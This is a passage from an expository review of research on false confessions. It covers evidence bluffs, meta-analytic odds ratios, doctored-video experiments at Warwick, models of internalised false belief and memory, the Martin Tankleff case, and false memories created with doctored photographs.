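According to interrogation manuals, a bluff should trouble only the guilty, because an innocent person has nothing to fear from evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin tested this in three experiments. In the first two, which used the computer crash, the experimenter said that a server had recorded every keystroke but that she couldn't check the record until she found her professor, who had the password. In the third, which used the cheating method, she said that a hidden camera had filmed the session but that a technician wouldn't be able to open the file for several hours.

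| Experiment | Signed without the bluff | Signed after the bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer crash, all innocent | 27% | 87% |
| 2. Computer crash, all innocent | 47% | 74% |
| 3. Cheating, innocent students | 0% | 50% |
| 3. Cheating, guilty students | 87% | 93% |

(In the second experiment, the reported total of 22 confessions among 38 students implies 42% without the bluff, so the 47% is probably a mistake.) In the first experiment, another group heard the usual false witness and no bluff, and 79% of them signed. The confession rate was therefore about as high with the bluff as with the lie. In a further group, the confederate said the students' hands had been nowhere near the key, and 36% still signed, so a witness in their favour gave no measurable protection.

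In the second experiment, three-quarters of the students who signed after the bluff named it as a reason when asked what they had been thinking, and nearly all of the students were at least fairly sure they were innocent. This supports the idea that they signed because they expected the recording to clear them. But some who refused also gave the bluff as their reason, since they were happy to wait for the recording. In the third experiment, 88% of the innocent students who signed mentioned the bluff, and so did 75% of those who refused. Trusting the evidence can evidently lead a person to sign or to refuse, and people aren't always good at explaining their decisions afterwards.

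John E. Reid and Associates, which teaches the Reid technique, rejects these findings in its *Research Review*. It objects that Perillo and Kassin ignored the legal guidelines for interrogation and used a scenario that no authority in the field recommends. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and detectives don't always do what trainers recommend, as the forged certificates in Virginia Beach showed. But its complaint about the script has some merit. Students in the third experiment who refused to sign were then told that if the recording cleared them, "obviously you won't get in trouble," which comes close to telling an innocent person that signing is safe.

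A better reason for caution is that Wilford and Wells, who also used the cheating method, got a different result. They told some students that camera footage nobody had yet viewed could reveal whether they had cheated, and this made no difference to how many confessed. Perillo and Kassin's groups were also small. In their third experiment, eight of 16 innocent students signed after the bluff, and none of 14 signed without it. An effect of that size may be real, but the true rate of signing after the bluff could easily be much lower than 50%.

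### What 29 experiments add up to

Catlin and colleagues published the most thorough summary of this research in 2024 for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in social science. They searched 17 databases up to May 2023 and found 27 articles reporting 29 experiments. In every experiment, volunteers were accused of wrongdoing and the researchers knew who was guilty.

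The reviewers combined the experiments in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. Some experiments might compare evidence lies with what they called "direct questioning", which usually means asking people whether they did it or asking them to sign. If others compare information-gathering interviews with direct questioning, the analysis can estimate how lies and information-gathering interviews differ, even if nobody tested them side by side.

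They found that the odds of a false confession were about three times as high with evidence ploys as with direct questioning (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 5.59). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

An odds ratio of 2.98 means that the odds of confessing roughly triple, not that three times as many people confess. If 10% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.98 gives 0.331, which converts back to a share of about 25% (0.331 divided by 1.331). The ends of the interval give 15% and 38%. If only 1% would confess without the lie, the same odds ratio raises the share to about 3%, and if half would, to about 75%. The increase therefore depends heavily on how many people would confess without the lie, and nobody knows that figure for real suspects.

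In the original experiment, Kassin and Kiechel found a rise from 48% to 94%, an odds ratio of about 17, which looks extreme beside this average.

Evidence ploys look even worse when compared with information-gathering interviews, with an odds ratio of 4.47 for false confessions. If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33% would confess after an evidence ploy. The confidence interval runs from 1.46 to 13.68, though, so the 33% could be anything from 14% to 60%. The estimate comes almost entirely from indirect comparison, because only one experiment compared the two methods directly and no innocent person confessed in it.

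The experiments give little sign that lying about evidence gets more guilty people to confess. Catlin and colleagues found no reliable difference in true confessions between evidence ploys and direct questioning. The ploys produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering interviews did, with an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.16 to 0.84). If 70% of guilty people would confess in an information-gathering interview, about 46% would do so after a ploy. In a study by Smalarz and colleagues, guilty students were less likely to confess after hearing about a false eyewitness than when the interrogator mentioned no witness. This may be because guilty people know what happened and can sometimes tell that the evidence is made up.

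The figure of 2.98 is an average across thirteen experiments that compared an evidence ploy with direct questioning, and the reviewers counted bluffs as ploys. Some of the experiments used only a bluff, some used a spoken lie, and in a few, researchers showed people a fake printout, statement or photograph. The average therefore doesn't show whether a forged object is worse than a spoken lie.

### How far to trust the average

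The team ran two analyses, and the one that separated evidence ploys from other tactics is the less reliable. It had six categories: direct questioning, information-gathering, evidence ploys, minimisation, maximisation, and combinations of tactics. Direct and indirect estimates in a network meta-analysis should roughly agree, but here they often didn't. Direct comparisons found fewer false confessions with evidence ploys than with minimisation (an odds ratio of 0.35), while the indirect estimate pointed to more (1.91). The review therefore doesn't show whether lying about evidence is more or less dangerous than offering sympathy and excuses.

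The two routes agreed in a simpler analysis that grouped all the accusatorial tactics together. Accusatorial methods had an odds ratio of 3.03 for false confessions compared with direct questioning (1.83 to 5.02). This is almost the same as the 2.98 for evidence ploys alone, which is some reassurance that the 2.98 isn't wildly off. The results still varied a great deal between experiments.

The published experiments may also be unrepresentative. If researchers don't publish small studies that found no effect, the small studies that are published will tend to show large effects. A statistical test found this pattern for false confessions (p = 0.008) but not for true ones. The reviewers accept that the effect of accusatorial methods compared with direct questioning may therefore be overstated.

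The updated review also reports that most effects were smaller than in the 2012 version, but this seems to be an arithmetical slip. Comparing the two versions meant converting odds ratios into a different measure. The conversion divides the natural logarithm of each odds ratio by 1.65, but the reported figures match base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the effect of accusatorial methods on false confessions, compared with direct questioning, is about 0.67 instead of 0.29, only slightly below the 2012 figure of 0.74.

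The average already includes the experiments that found no effect, but two of them barely affect it. When nobody confesses in either group, the odds ratio can't be calculated, and the usual methods either leave the study out or give it little weight. This applies to the broken-lamp experiment and to a study by Wachi and colleagues, in which officers questioned 234 men, some of them with a focus on the evidence, and none of the 120 innocent men confessed. The Wachi study is the only one of the 29 in which the reviewers could tell that working police officers did the questioning.

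That is the closest any of these experiments comes to a real interrogation, and it is the best evidence that the laboratory effect may not carry over. But the confederate invited every man to cheat, so the innocent group consisted only of those who refused, and people who can refuse a confederate can probably refuse a detective too. Russano and colleagues randomly chose whom to invite, so their innocent group included people who would have given in.

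### From students to suspects

Most of the experiments (79%) used college students, and 69% took place in the United States. Participants faced consequences such as lost course credit or an angry professor, which are far less serious than prison for arson, so Russano and colleagues expected confession rates to be lower in real life. *So Misunderstood*, an article published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, notes that some American courts have ruled that the ALT key experiment has no merit.

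Researchers also drop volunteers who see through the set-up. Perillo and Kassin excluded seven of the 79 students in their first experiment for being suspicious. Excluding someone who guessed that the crash was staged makes sense, since real suspects don't think their arrest is an experiment. But that person probably suspects a planted witness too, so the exclusions may remove some of the people least likely to fall for a lie.

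Other differences suggest that the danger is greater in real interrogations than in the laboratory. An experimenter asks for a signature a few times and then stops, while interrogations that lead to proven false confessions tend to last many hours. In the overnight experiment, the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among participants who said they were very sleepy. Detectives also combine tactics, and using minimisation and a deal together produced more than twice as many false confessions as using either alone.

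Some attempts to make the experiments more realistic have produced similar patterns of confessions, including a version of the cheating method in which students faced a threat of legal instead of academic consequences. Accused students also say they don't feel free to leave. These findings make it reasonable to trust the direction of the effect more than its size. In a survey of 87 confession experts, 94% thought the claim that false evidence raises the risk of a false confession was reliable enough to present in court, though the survey didn't cover how much it raises the risk.

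## Being shown false evidence compared with being told of it

Finding out whether Daniel is at greater risk once the detective plays the recording requires comparing people who are only told about the evidence with people who also see it. An average that combines spoken lies with forged objects doesn't make that comparison, and few researchers have made it. Most of the work comes from Kimberley Wade and colleagues at the University of Warwick in England, who made their fakes with ordinary video-editing software.

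### The red cross

Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, invited 30 students to what they called a study of gambling. Each student sat at a computer with two piles of fake money, one to gamble with and one for the bank. The experimenter said that the first pile was the previous participant's winnings and that the student should try to increase it for the next one. The experimenter then started a camera in full view and left the room.

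The game was a quiz with 15 multiple-choice questions, and the students bet on each answer. The screen showed a green tick and an instruction to take money from the bank after a right answer, or a red cross and an instruction to give money back after a wrong one. The questions were hard, and the students got about ten wrong.

The students then had a break of two or three hours, during which the researchers made doctored clips for only the 15 students randomly assigned to see one. They took 10 to 20 seconds of each student's recording in which the student had answered correctly and collected the winnings, and replaced the tick on the monitor with a cross. The rest of the clip was real, but it now seemed to show the student taking money after a wrong answer.

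When the students came back, the experimenter told all of them that the video showed them taking money they should have returned, and that this had ruined their data and the next person's. The told group only heard this, while the shown group also watched the clip, twice if they asked to. The experimenter then asked each student to sign a handwritten confession. Students who signed would lose their £6 fee, and those who refused would have to see the professor in charge, who would decide whether to pay them. If a student refused, the experimenter said the professor would probably decide not to pay because the video was so clear, and asked the student once more to sign.

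A signature is weak evidence of what somebody believes, so the researchers sent the students to a waiting room where a woman posing as another participant was already sitting. She asked which study they were in and why they were waiting, and a hidden recorder captured the conversation. Two raters later read the transcripts without knowing who had seen a clip. They counted "I think I messed up his experiment" as partial belief and "I took money when I was supposed to give it back" as full belief. They also noted whether students guessed at how the mistake might have happened or described how it had happened.

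In a second experiment, Nash and Wade accused 30 new students of wrongly taking money three times instead of once, and doctored the video in three places. They had asked 20 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 7, how plausible it was that someone could wrongly take money and not remember it. Ratings averaged 3.30 for one mistake and 1.75 for three.

| Number of students, out of 15 in each group | Told, one offence | Shown, one offence | Told, three offences | Shown, three offences |
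|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Signed in the end | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Believed it at least partly | 10 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Believed it fully | 9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Guessed or invented details | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All 60 students were innocent, as the unedited recordings confirmed, but 58 signed a confession. Seeing the edited clip rather than being told about it made no difference to how many signed, but more of those who saw it believed the accusation. In the first experiment, everyone who saw the clip believed the accusation to some degree, compared with 67% of those who were only told about it. In the second, 73% of the shown group believed it fully, compared with 13% of the told group, and 33% of the shown group guessed at or invented details, while nobody in the told group did. When the experimenter explained the deception, one student replied,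 "You're kidding? I really thought I did that!"

In the first experiment, about as many people in each group fully believed the accusation, so the groups differ only if partial believers are counted too. In the second, they differ reliably only on full belief. Measuring belief in two ways makes it more likely that a chance difference will look like a real effect, but combining the experiments removes most of this concern. Across both, 28 of the 30 students who saw a clip believed the accusation at least partly, and 21 believed it fully. Of the 30 who didn't see one, 19 believed it at least partly and 11 fully. On either measure, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one or two times in a hundred.

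The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The second experiment had 15 people in each group, so its 60-point gap in full belief is compatible with a true gap of about 25 to 80 points.

Students who were only told of the clip seem to have been less likely to believe a less plausible accusation. Nine of 15 fully believed the experimenter when accused of one slip, but only two did when accused of three. Among students who saw the clip, the number was almost the same (ten, then 11). A spoken claim seems to be nearly enough when people already think they might have done the thing, and a recording seems to matter more when they don't. That would make a recording more dangerous than a spoken claim for Daniel, who finds the idea that he burned down a garage absurd. But this compares two experiments with different students, and three slips in a quiz are still much easier to overlook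 than arson.

### Why nearly everyone signed

In both experiments, 14 or 15 of the 15 students in the told group signed, so the shown group had little or no room to sign more often. The terms help to explain why so many signed. Signing cost £6, while refusing meant an awkward meeting with a professor and, by the experimenter's account, probably losing the £6 anyway. Even a student certain of their innocence might reasonably have signed to avoid the meeting.

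The only sign of a difference is in how quickly the students gave in. Over the two experiments, 29 of the 30 who saw a clip signed the confession at the first request, compared with 23 of the 30 who were only told about it. That difference is borderline statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that seeing the recording lowered resistance.

Nash and Wade also had no group that heard the accusation without any mention of video, and they acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the video evidence or the gambling task had produced the high rate of confessions. *The Impact of Evidence Presentation on False Confessions* (Mackinnon, 2016), a master's thesis from Appalachian State University, gives some idea of how such a group might have responded. The experimenter accused 80 innocent students of cheating on a memory test and said she would report them for academic misconduct unless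 they signed a statement. With no evidence mentioned, 85% signed, compared with 90% when she said a camera had recorded them, 95% when she vaguely claimed that evidence existed, and 70% when she cited a witness. None of the lies made a statistically reliable difference.

Mackinnon's students were only told about evidence, so the thesis provides no comparison between telling and showing. But it shows how an experiment can make refusing to sign so unattractive that the evidence doesn't affect whether people sign. The same may be true of some interrogations. If a detective has convinced Daniel that he can't go home until he signs, the video may make little difference.

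The missing group doesn't affect the comparison between telling and showing, since those students differed only in whether they watched the clip. But without that group, it is unclear how much of the told group's belief came from the claim about a video and how much from a confident person in charge saying they had done it. Many of the told students said they wouldn't have believed the accusation without the mention of video, though people are poor judges of what influences their beliefs.

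### Witnesses who signed against somebody else

The Warwick group had more room to detect an effect when they changed who was accused. In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, Wade, Green and Nash (2010) had each participant gamble beside a partner, who worked for the researchers and played honestly. The experimenter later said that the partner had cheated, and asked the participant to sign a statement saying they had seen it. The statement could be used in disciplinary action. Some participants saw a doctored video of the partner cheating, some were only told that a video existed, and some were not told of any video.

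Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as those in either of the other groups. The University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports that almost 50% of the shown group went along with the video. Overall, 28% signed, so if the groups were of similar size, about one in six signed in each of the other two. This experiment had the control group that the earlier ones lacked, and merely claiming to have a video seems to have had almost no effect.

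According to the university's announcement, these people were prepared to believe the video over what they had seen with their own eyes. A signature isn't enough to show that, because somebody might sign out of trust in the experimenter, or to be helpful, without having changed their mind. They also had few observations of their own to rely on, since they had been concentrating on their own bets and may never have looked at their partner's screen.

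A later experiment tested how much the person presenting the evidence matters. Wright, Nash and Wade (2015), in *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations*, used the same set-up with 72 students and staff. With half of them the experimenter made friendly conversation before the game and stayed friendly afterwards, and with the other half she turned away and answered in monosyllables. She told everyone that a video showed the partner cheating, and showed half of each group a doctored clip. She also told them to sign only if they had seen the cheating themselves. The published odds ratios correspond to these numbers of people signing at the first request:

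| | Unfriendly experimenter | Friendly experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Told of the video | 1 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Told and shown the video | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

After a second request, 24 of the 36 people who had seen the clip (67%) had signed, compared with 14 of the 36 who had only heard about it (39%). By then, seeing the clip rather than only hearing about it roughly tripled the odds of signing, as did friendliness.

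At the first request, though, nearly all of the clip's effect was on people who had met the unfriendly experimenter. Wright and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that charm and video both make the accuser more credible, so each adds less when the other is present. An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Why do doctored images distort memory?* (Nash, Wade and Brewer, 2009), also suggested that credibility is a large part of what makes fake images persuasive. If this is right, a fake recording is most useful to a detective whom the suspect distrusts, and suspects are likely to distrust most detectives by the third hour of an accusatorial interrogation.

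A flaw in the study is that the researchers dropped and replaced 21 participants whose ratings of the experimenter didn't match how friendly she was meant to seem. Of these, 20 had met the unfriendly version and still found her fairly pleasant. This left the unfriendly groups with people who really disliked her, which may have reduced the number who signed (one of 18).

Few of the 38 people who signed came to believe they remembered the cheating. Seven (18%) made up details when they talked to a stranger afterwards. One claimed to have seen, out of the corner of their eye, their partner "scooping up a lot of money". The invented details came from all four groups, so the clip can't explain them.

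Signing a statement against a partner is different from confessing, and probably easier, because someone else bears the consequences. It is still relevant to forged evidence in police work, because a detective who has faked a video of Daniel could show it to Daniel's girlfriend, who wasn't with him that evening and has no memory that could contradict it.

### Forgeries that added little or nothing

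Other experiments give less support to the idea that seeing false evidence is worse than hearing of it. In one from Deborah Wright's doctoral thesis (Warwick, 2013), summarised in a review by Catlin and colleagues, one group saw a fabricated photograph of the wrongdoing, one read a false written account of it, one got both, and one got neither. The group that got only the text was the most likely to confess, and those who saw the photograph confessed no more often than those who got no evidence. In a further experiment, false evidence had more effect when the text came before the photograph than when it came after.

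The finding that a written account had more effect than a photograph came from the same laboratory as the gambling studies, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that pictures are uniquely dangerous. A still photograph might have less effect than a video because it can't show a sequence of actions. A written account can also spell out what the person did, whereas a photograph has to be interpreted. Or the participants may have noticed something wrong with the photograph. The summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

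Russano, Narchet and Meissner presented a study of forged evidence at a conference in 2005. Using the cheating method, they showed some of the accused students a forged written confession that appeared to be signed by the other student in the room. This made no difference to how many guilty or innocent students confessed.

This resembles the old police trick of claiming that an accomplice has talked, but the innocent students had been in the room with the supposed accomplice and knew they hadn't shared any answers. They therefore knew that the signed statement was a lie or a mistake. Daniel would know the same if a friend claimed that the two of them had set the fire together. The friend's statement might work better if it described things that Daniel hadn't witnessed.

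Redlich and Goodman (2003) ran a version of the computer-crash experiment with minors and college students, and found that false confessions were more common among participants who saw a fake printout showing that they had hit the ALT key. The comparison group was neither shown the printout nor told about it, so the claim alone may have been enough to produce the effect. A spoken claim had no effect in Blair's three-key experiment, but the two studies are only loosely comparable because the accusation in Blair's was much harder to believe.

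The preprint *Caught on Camera* used real footage instead. Its 130 participants were either guilty or innocent of a staged theft and had a financial or similar incentive tied to their responses. In a mock police interview, some watched video that linked them to the theft without proving their guilt, and others read a matching description. Both the guilty and the innocent denied the theft less often after the video than after the description. The guilty tended to confess instead, while the innocent more often said nothing.

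According to the paper, the experiment was too small to be sure of these patterns, and nobody lied about the evidence. But it improves on the Warwick work by including guilty people and giving both groups the same information in different forms. The result suggests that footage can take away an innocent person's will to argue without producing an immediate confession.

Silence would protect Daniel if the questioning ended there. But in the Reid technique, as Mackinnon describes it, a suspect who has stopped objecting and seems defeated is nearly ready to be asked a question whose two answers are both incriminating. An interviewer gathering information might ask an innocent person what the footage shows, but an interrogator who already presumes guilt is likely to take the silence as a sign that a guilty person has run out of lies.

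### A short delay and a second showing

All the Warwick gambling studies confronted people on the same day as the task. In *Delay and déjà vu* (2013), Wright, Wade and Watson tested whether timing matters. Participants took a hazard-spotting driving test, and the researchers then falsely accused them of cheating. In the first experiment, some saw a fake video or photograph of the cheating only after a nine-minute delay. In the second, some saw the false evidence more than once, with or without a delay.

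Delaying or repeating the evidence made people more likely than the control groups to believe that they had cheated and to describe how they had done it. Repeating it over a period of time had the strongest effect. Wright's thesis reports similar findings from what appear to be the same two experiments, so it shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

Detectives usually question suspects days or weeks after a crime, much longer than nine minutes, and by then anyone's memory of an ordinary evening is weaker. A detective with a clip on a tablet can replay it as often as he likes. If he comes back with another camera angle, Daniel might take it as independent confirmation, though no experiment has tested this. Several fakes that agree with one another would plausibly be more persuasive than one fake shown repeatedly, but each new version also adds chances for mistakes.

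### What a recording adds, and where it can fail

Nash and Wade thought the clip might have worked by making the accusation seem more plausible, by making the experimenter more credible, or by giving the students something to build an explanation on. Their experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, but the recorded conversations give some sense of what was going on.

One student told the stranger in the waiting room about taking money after wrong answers. Asked whether they remembered doing it, the student said, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." The student treated the recording as a better witness than their own memory, much as Peter Reilly treated the polygraph. This is a false belief without a false memory, and most of the students who came to accept the accusation were in this position. (The theories of how a person gets from one to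 the other are a separate subject.)

A spoken claim can also lead a suspect to defer to outside evidence, but the suspect has to take the detective's word that the evidence exists. A recording seems to let the suspect examine the evidence directly. Daniel can distrust the detective completely and still believe the video, as long as it doesn't occur to him that the detective made it.

The clip also gave students material for guesses. Those who had seen it were more likely to offer reasons for their supposed mistake. One had expected to get the question right, and another mentioned not concentrating and the two piles of money being close together. These explanations were plausible even though the mistake never happened, and details like them could later make a confession convincing. If Daniel watches himself approach the garage from the left, he can say that he came from the left. If the forger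 worked from real photographs of the scene, Daniel's confession would then contain facts that prosecutors might say only the culprit could have known.

Only three of the 60 students described taking the money as though it had really happened, and all three had seen a clip. Even counting guesses, only seven of the 30 who saw a clip gave any account. The stranger in the waiting room asked about it briefly and didn't push, whereas interrogators routinely ask suspects to go over what happened until the story is complete.

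A fake video also gives a suspect more details to check than a spoken lie does. If police tell Daniel "We have you on camera," he can check almost nothing, and he will probably imagine footage that fits what he remembers of that night. A video has to show his jacket, his shoes, his walk, the time of night, and whether the garage door was open. If he spots a detail that is definitely wrong, such as a jacket he wasn't wearing, he has good reason to think that the police made the video, and he may also conclude that they have no real evidence.

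Wright's thesis fits this idea, since text leaves more to the imagination than a photograph does, but doesn't test it. The lamp experiment, in which nobody confessed, also fits. Smalarz and colleagues came closest to testing a lie that the accused could see through. Some of the students who were told about a false eyewitness had been with a third person, while others knew that nobody else could have seen them. Both versions made guilty students less likely to confess, which suggests that they saw through even the plausible lie.

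Nash and Wade's clips contained hardly any false detail for students to notice. They showed the real student, in their own clothes, making a movement they had made a few hours earlier. The only false detail was a red cross in place of a green tick, and few people could remember which they had seen for one question out of 15 or 18. By contrast, an AI tool would have to invent the whole episode in Daniel's video. The experiments are a much better guide to what might happen if a detective took genuine footage of Daniel walking past the shop with a carrier bag and used AI to turn the bag into a petrol can. That forgery would be easier to make than a complete scene, and harder for Daniel to dispute, since he would remember the walk.

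Forgeries are also hard to check when they show events the suspect couldn't have witnessed, or when he remembers little because he was drunk or exhausted or the night in question was several months ago. Daniel's three beers matter more here than the quality of the video. A clip full of errors might convince someone who remembers nothing of the evening more easily than a nearly perfect one would convince someone who spent it at home with his mother.

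General knowledge about fakery did little to protect the students in 2008. Nash and Wade asked 66 volunteers to name photo- and video-editing programs, and three-quarters could name at least one. Half had edited digital media themselves. Four participants in the second experiment became suspicious. Two of them had seen the doctored video, but neither suggested that anyone had tampered with it. The researchers replaced all four, as is usual in such studies, and may have excluded some of the people best able to resist the false evidence.

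Most people today have heard of deepfakes, so a repeat of the experiment might find more doubters. But the participants in 2008 knew that video could be edited, and they seem to have had no reason to think that a university researcher would do it to them. Suspects who believe that police aren't allowed to invent evidence are in much the same position.

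## How people come to believe and remember acts they did not commit

Most of the students who accepted Nash and Wade's accusation believed they had taken the money but did not remember taking it. Daniel would be harder to convince than they were because he starts with a clear idea of where he was on the night of the fire. He would have to stop trusting that idea before he could believe he burned down the garage. To remember doing it, he would also need a source for the details.

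### Five stages from doubt to retraction

Gudjonsson and colleagues describe the usual route to an internalised false confession in five stages:

1. Trigger. An arrest, leading questions or an attack on the suspect's memory makes him distrust what he remembers.
2. Plausibility. While he is confused, the police persuade him that he could have done it.
3. Acceptance. He gives up his own belief in his innocence and accepts that the event may have happened.
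4. Reconstruction. He tries to make sense of what happened, often with help from the police or after a visit to the crime scene. This is where most of the confabulation comes in.
5. Resolution. The confusion lifts and he usually retracts the confession.

The first stage produces a state that Gudjonsson and MacKeith call memory distrust syndrome. Some distrust of memory is ordinary, and most people who can't remember locking the door will go back and check. A suspect in an interrogation room can check his memory only against what the detective tells him.

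The psychologist Daniel Schacter argues that people don't normally get past the second stage because they use the distinctiveness heuristic, a rule of thumb by which they expect a striking experience to leave striking details in memory. An innocent man accused of arson, for example, would expect to remember the smell of petrol and the heat if he had lit the fire, so not remembering them is good evidence that he didn't. In Schacter's account, Peter Reilly abandoned this rule under questioning. Suspects are most likely to abandon it when they have some reason to think they could have forgotten even a violent act, such as having been drinking or believing that they repressed the memory.

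Researchers disagree about how firmly such suspects believe in their guilt, and for how long. Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo think the word "internalised" is misleading, because a belief that police induce is unstable and lasts only as long as the situation that produced it. Gudjonsson accepts much of this, concluding that most such suspects never fully believe they are guilty, and confess because they accept that the event may have happened or probably did. Most lose this belief within hours. But he thinks Ofshe and Leo had ordinary interrogations in mind, and that more extreme ones can have effects lasting months or even years.

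The five stages describe people who confessed, so they don't show how many suspects begin to doubt their memory but recover without confessing. Recovery could easily be the more common outcome.

### "Would I remember it?"

In 2002, the psychologists Giuliana Mazzoni and Irving Kirsch published a model that helps explain how a person gets through the second and third stages. They called it metacognitive because it concerns people's judgements about their own memory. In the model, people who are asked whether something happened to them first search their memory. If something comes to mind that feels like a recollection, they usually conclude that the event occurred. If nothing does, they consider whether they would expect to remember it. If they would, they take the lack of a memory as a sign that it never happened. Otherwise, they have to rely on how plausible the event seems and what other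 people or records say about it.

The experimenter's word alone convinced more of Nash and Wade's students that they had made one slip than that they had made three, perhaps because people would be more likely to expect to remember three.

Under the model, a false recording could affect Daniel in two ways. If he already doubts that he would remember the evening, the recording is the best information he has. If he is sure that he would remember, he has to find the recording so convincing that he decides he must be capable of forgetting what it shows him doing. The second way is much harder, but a detective could make it easier by suggesting that he had a blackout.

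Some evidence suggests that belief in an event builds on its plausibility, and memory of it builds on belief. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which people rated how plausible ten possible childhood events were, how strongly they believed each event had happened, and how well they remembered it. Belief was at least as strong as memory in 95.7% of the ratings. People therefore seldom claim to remember something they don't believe happened, at least until somebody tells them that it never did.

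Neither the stages nor the metacognitive model explains why an invented scene would come to feel like a memory. The usual explanation is source monitoring, which Wade, Garry and colleagues summarise in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*. Mental images don't show where they came from, so people judge from an image's qualities whether it comes from experience or from imagination, a dream or a fantasy. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, and sometimes get it wrong. If a detective asks Daniel to picture himself on the drive, and asks again two hours later, the picture may come back so easily and in such detail that he mistakes it for a memory.

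Imagining an event can by itself make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. A recording could add to this by giving Daniel a picture he didn't have to invent. But a security camera would show him from across the road, which might remind him that the picture came from a screen, although people also see some of their real memories from the outside.

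A false record should therefore have most of its effect in the first three stages, when the suspect is deciding what to believe. In the fourth, it supplies material for a false memory. Experiments with childhood photographs have tried to determine whether pictures are better material than words.

### Martin Tankleff

It can be hard to place a real suspect in these stages, as in the Tankleff case, where a detective invented an accusation by the suspect's dying father. Nobody recorded the interview. The fullest account of it is in a federal judge's order in Tankleff's lawsuit against the county, which sets out what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed (Seybert, 2017, *Tankleff v. The County of Suffolk et al*).

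Tankleff called for an ambulance at about 6:11 a.m. on 7 September 1988, after finding his parents covered in blood. Detectives James McCready and Norman Rein began interviewing him at police headquarters at about 9:40. By their account, they started to accuse him at around 11:15, and the lie about his father came at about 11:54, a time Tankleff disputes. If the detectives are right, they had been openly accusing him for only about 40 minutes by then, but he had been answering questions for over two hours with only a cup of coffee to drink.

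The trigger was a series of claims about evidence. Tankleff says McCready told him police had found his hair in his mother's hand, which McCready denied saying. Tankleff also says McCready told him a humidity test proved he had showered that morning. McCready admitted there was no such test but said he might have mentioned one. McCready then left the room, pretended to take a phone call, and came back with the lie about Tankleff's father.

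Tankleff didn't give in at once. He replied that his father must have seen him giving first aid, and he offered to take a polygraph test, which suggests that he still trusted his memory and was looking for an innocent explanation of the evidence. By his account, the detectives kept saying that his father would not lie about this, and he began to think he might have done it because his father had never lied to him. He also said he had slept through the attacks, so he had no memories from that time that could contradict the accusation.

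Tankleff began to consider his guilt plausible when he asked, "could I have blacked out and done it?" Both sides agree that the detectives had not suggested a blackout. *People v Tankleff* (Rivera, 2007), the appeal judgment that later ordered a new trial, records that he also asked whether he could be possessed, and that Rein answered, "Marty, I think that's what happened to you." McCready then asked whether he had killed his mother and hurt his father, and Tankleff said, "Yeah I did it."

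The detectives supplied most of the reconstruction. They suggested that Tankleff had been naked, had hit his mother with a dumbbell, and had cut her throat with a knife that was lying beside some watermelon rinds in the kitchen, and he agreed to each suggestion. Tankleff points out that these details matched what the detectives had already seen in the house, and that the confession left out things they learned only later, such as that the killer had worn gloves. He said he told them he didn't remember doing anything, but went along with it if they said he had.

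He recanted almost immediately. When his sister asked by phone that day whether he had told the police he was responsible, he said, "yes, they made me." But he also told her he was sorry and needed psychiatric help.

Tankleff seems to have reached the third stage, at least briefly, but there is little sign of a false memory. He says he began to believe he might have done it, but also that he broke down and told the detectives what they wanted to hear, which is closer to a compliant confession. He may have moved between self-doubt and compliance within an hour, and both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to shape their accounts.

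According to Tankleff, McCready also said that police had recorded his father's accusation and would play it to him later. McCready could not have produced such a recording in 1988. A convincing fake of the father's voice would have given Tankleff no new information about the murders, but it would have ruled out, in his mind, the possibility that McCready was lying or had misheard.

A jury convicted Tankleff in 1990 after seven days of deliberation, in a case centred on his confession. The appeal court vacated the convictions in December 2007 because of new evidence, including several unconnected witnesses who implicated other people. Rivera did not accept that Tankleff had proved his actual innocence. The prosecution declined to retry Tankleff, and a judge dropped the charges in July 2008, as News 12's *Judge formally drops Tankleff murder charges* (2008) reported. Tankleff had spent more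 than 17 years in prison, and the National Registry of Exonerations lists him.

### The balloon ride that never happened

Psychologists can't ethically persuade volunteers that they have killed somebody, so much of the research on false memories concerns harmless childhood events. In 2002, researchers in New Zealand and Canada published the first test of whether doctored photographs could create false memories. They collected old family photos from the relatives of 20 people and used Photoshop to paste each person, as a child, into the basket of a hot-air balloon. The relatives confirmed that none of the 20 had ever been in one.

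An interviewer showed each participant the fake photograph and three genuine ones and asked them to recall all four events. Those who couldn't remember the balloon ride did an exercise in which they closed their eyes and pictured the weather, the people with them and the view over the side. Participants took the pictures home and tried to remember the events for a few minutes each night. Each participant had three interviews over one to two weeks.

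No participant remembered the balloon ride on first seeing the photograph. By the end of the first interview, seven remembered it partly or clearly. By the end of the third, ten of the 20 participants did, and four of those had clear memories with consistent details that weren't in the picture. One participant who at first had no memory of the ride later said it took place at a local school, probably on a Saturday, and cost about $10. Less than a third of what participants said about the balloon came from the photograph, so they had supplied most of the content themselves.

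Participants who recalled the ride were on average 44.5% confident that it had taken place, compared with about 91% for the true events they recalled. The study had no group that did the same imagery exercises without a photograph, so it doesn't show how much the photograph contributed to the false memories.

In 2005 two of the same researchers compared the photograph with a written description of about 45 words, and the description produced more false memories. The researchers suggested that a description feels more familiar and is easier to process because readers fill it in with their own knowledge. A photograph leaves less room for this because it fixes details such as the colour of the balloon and who was in the basket.

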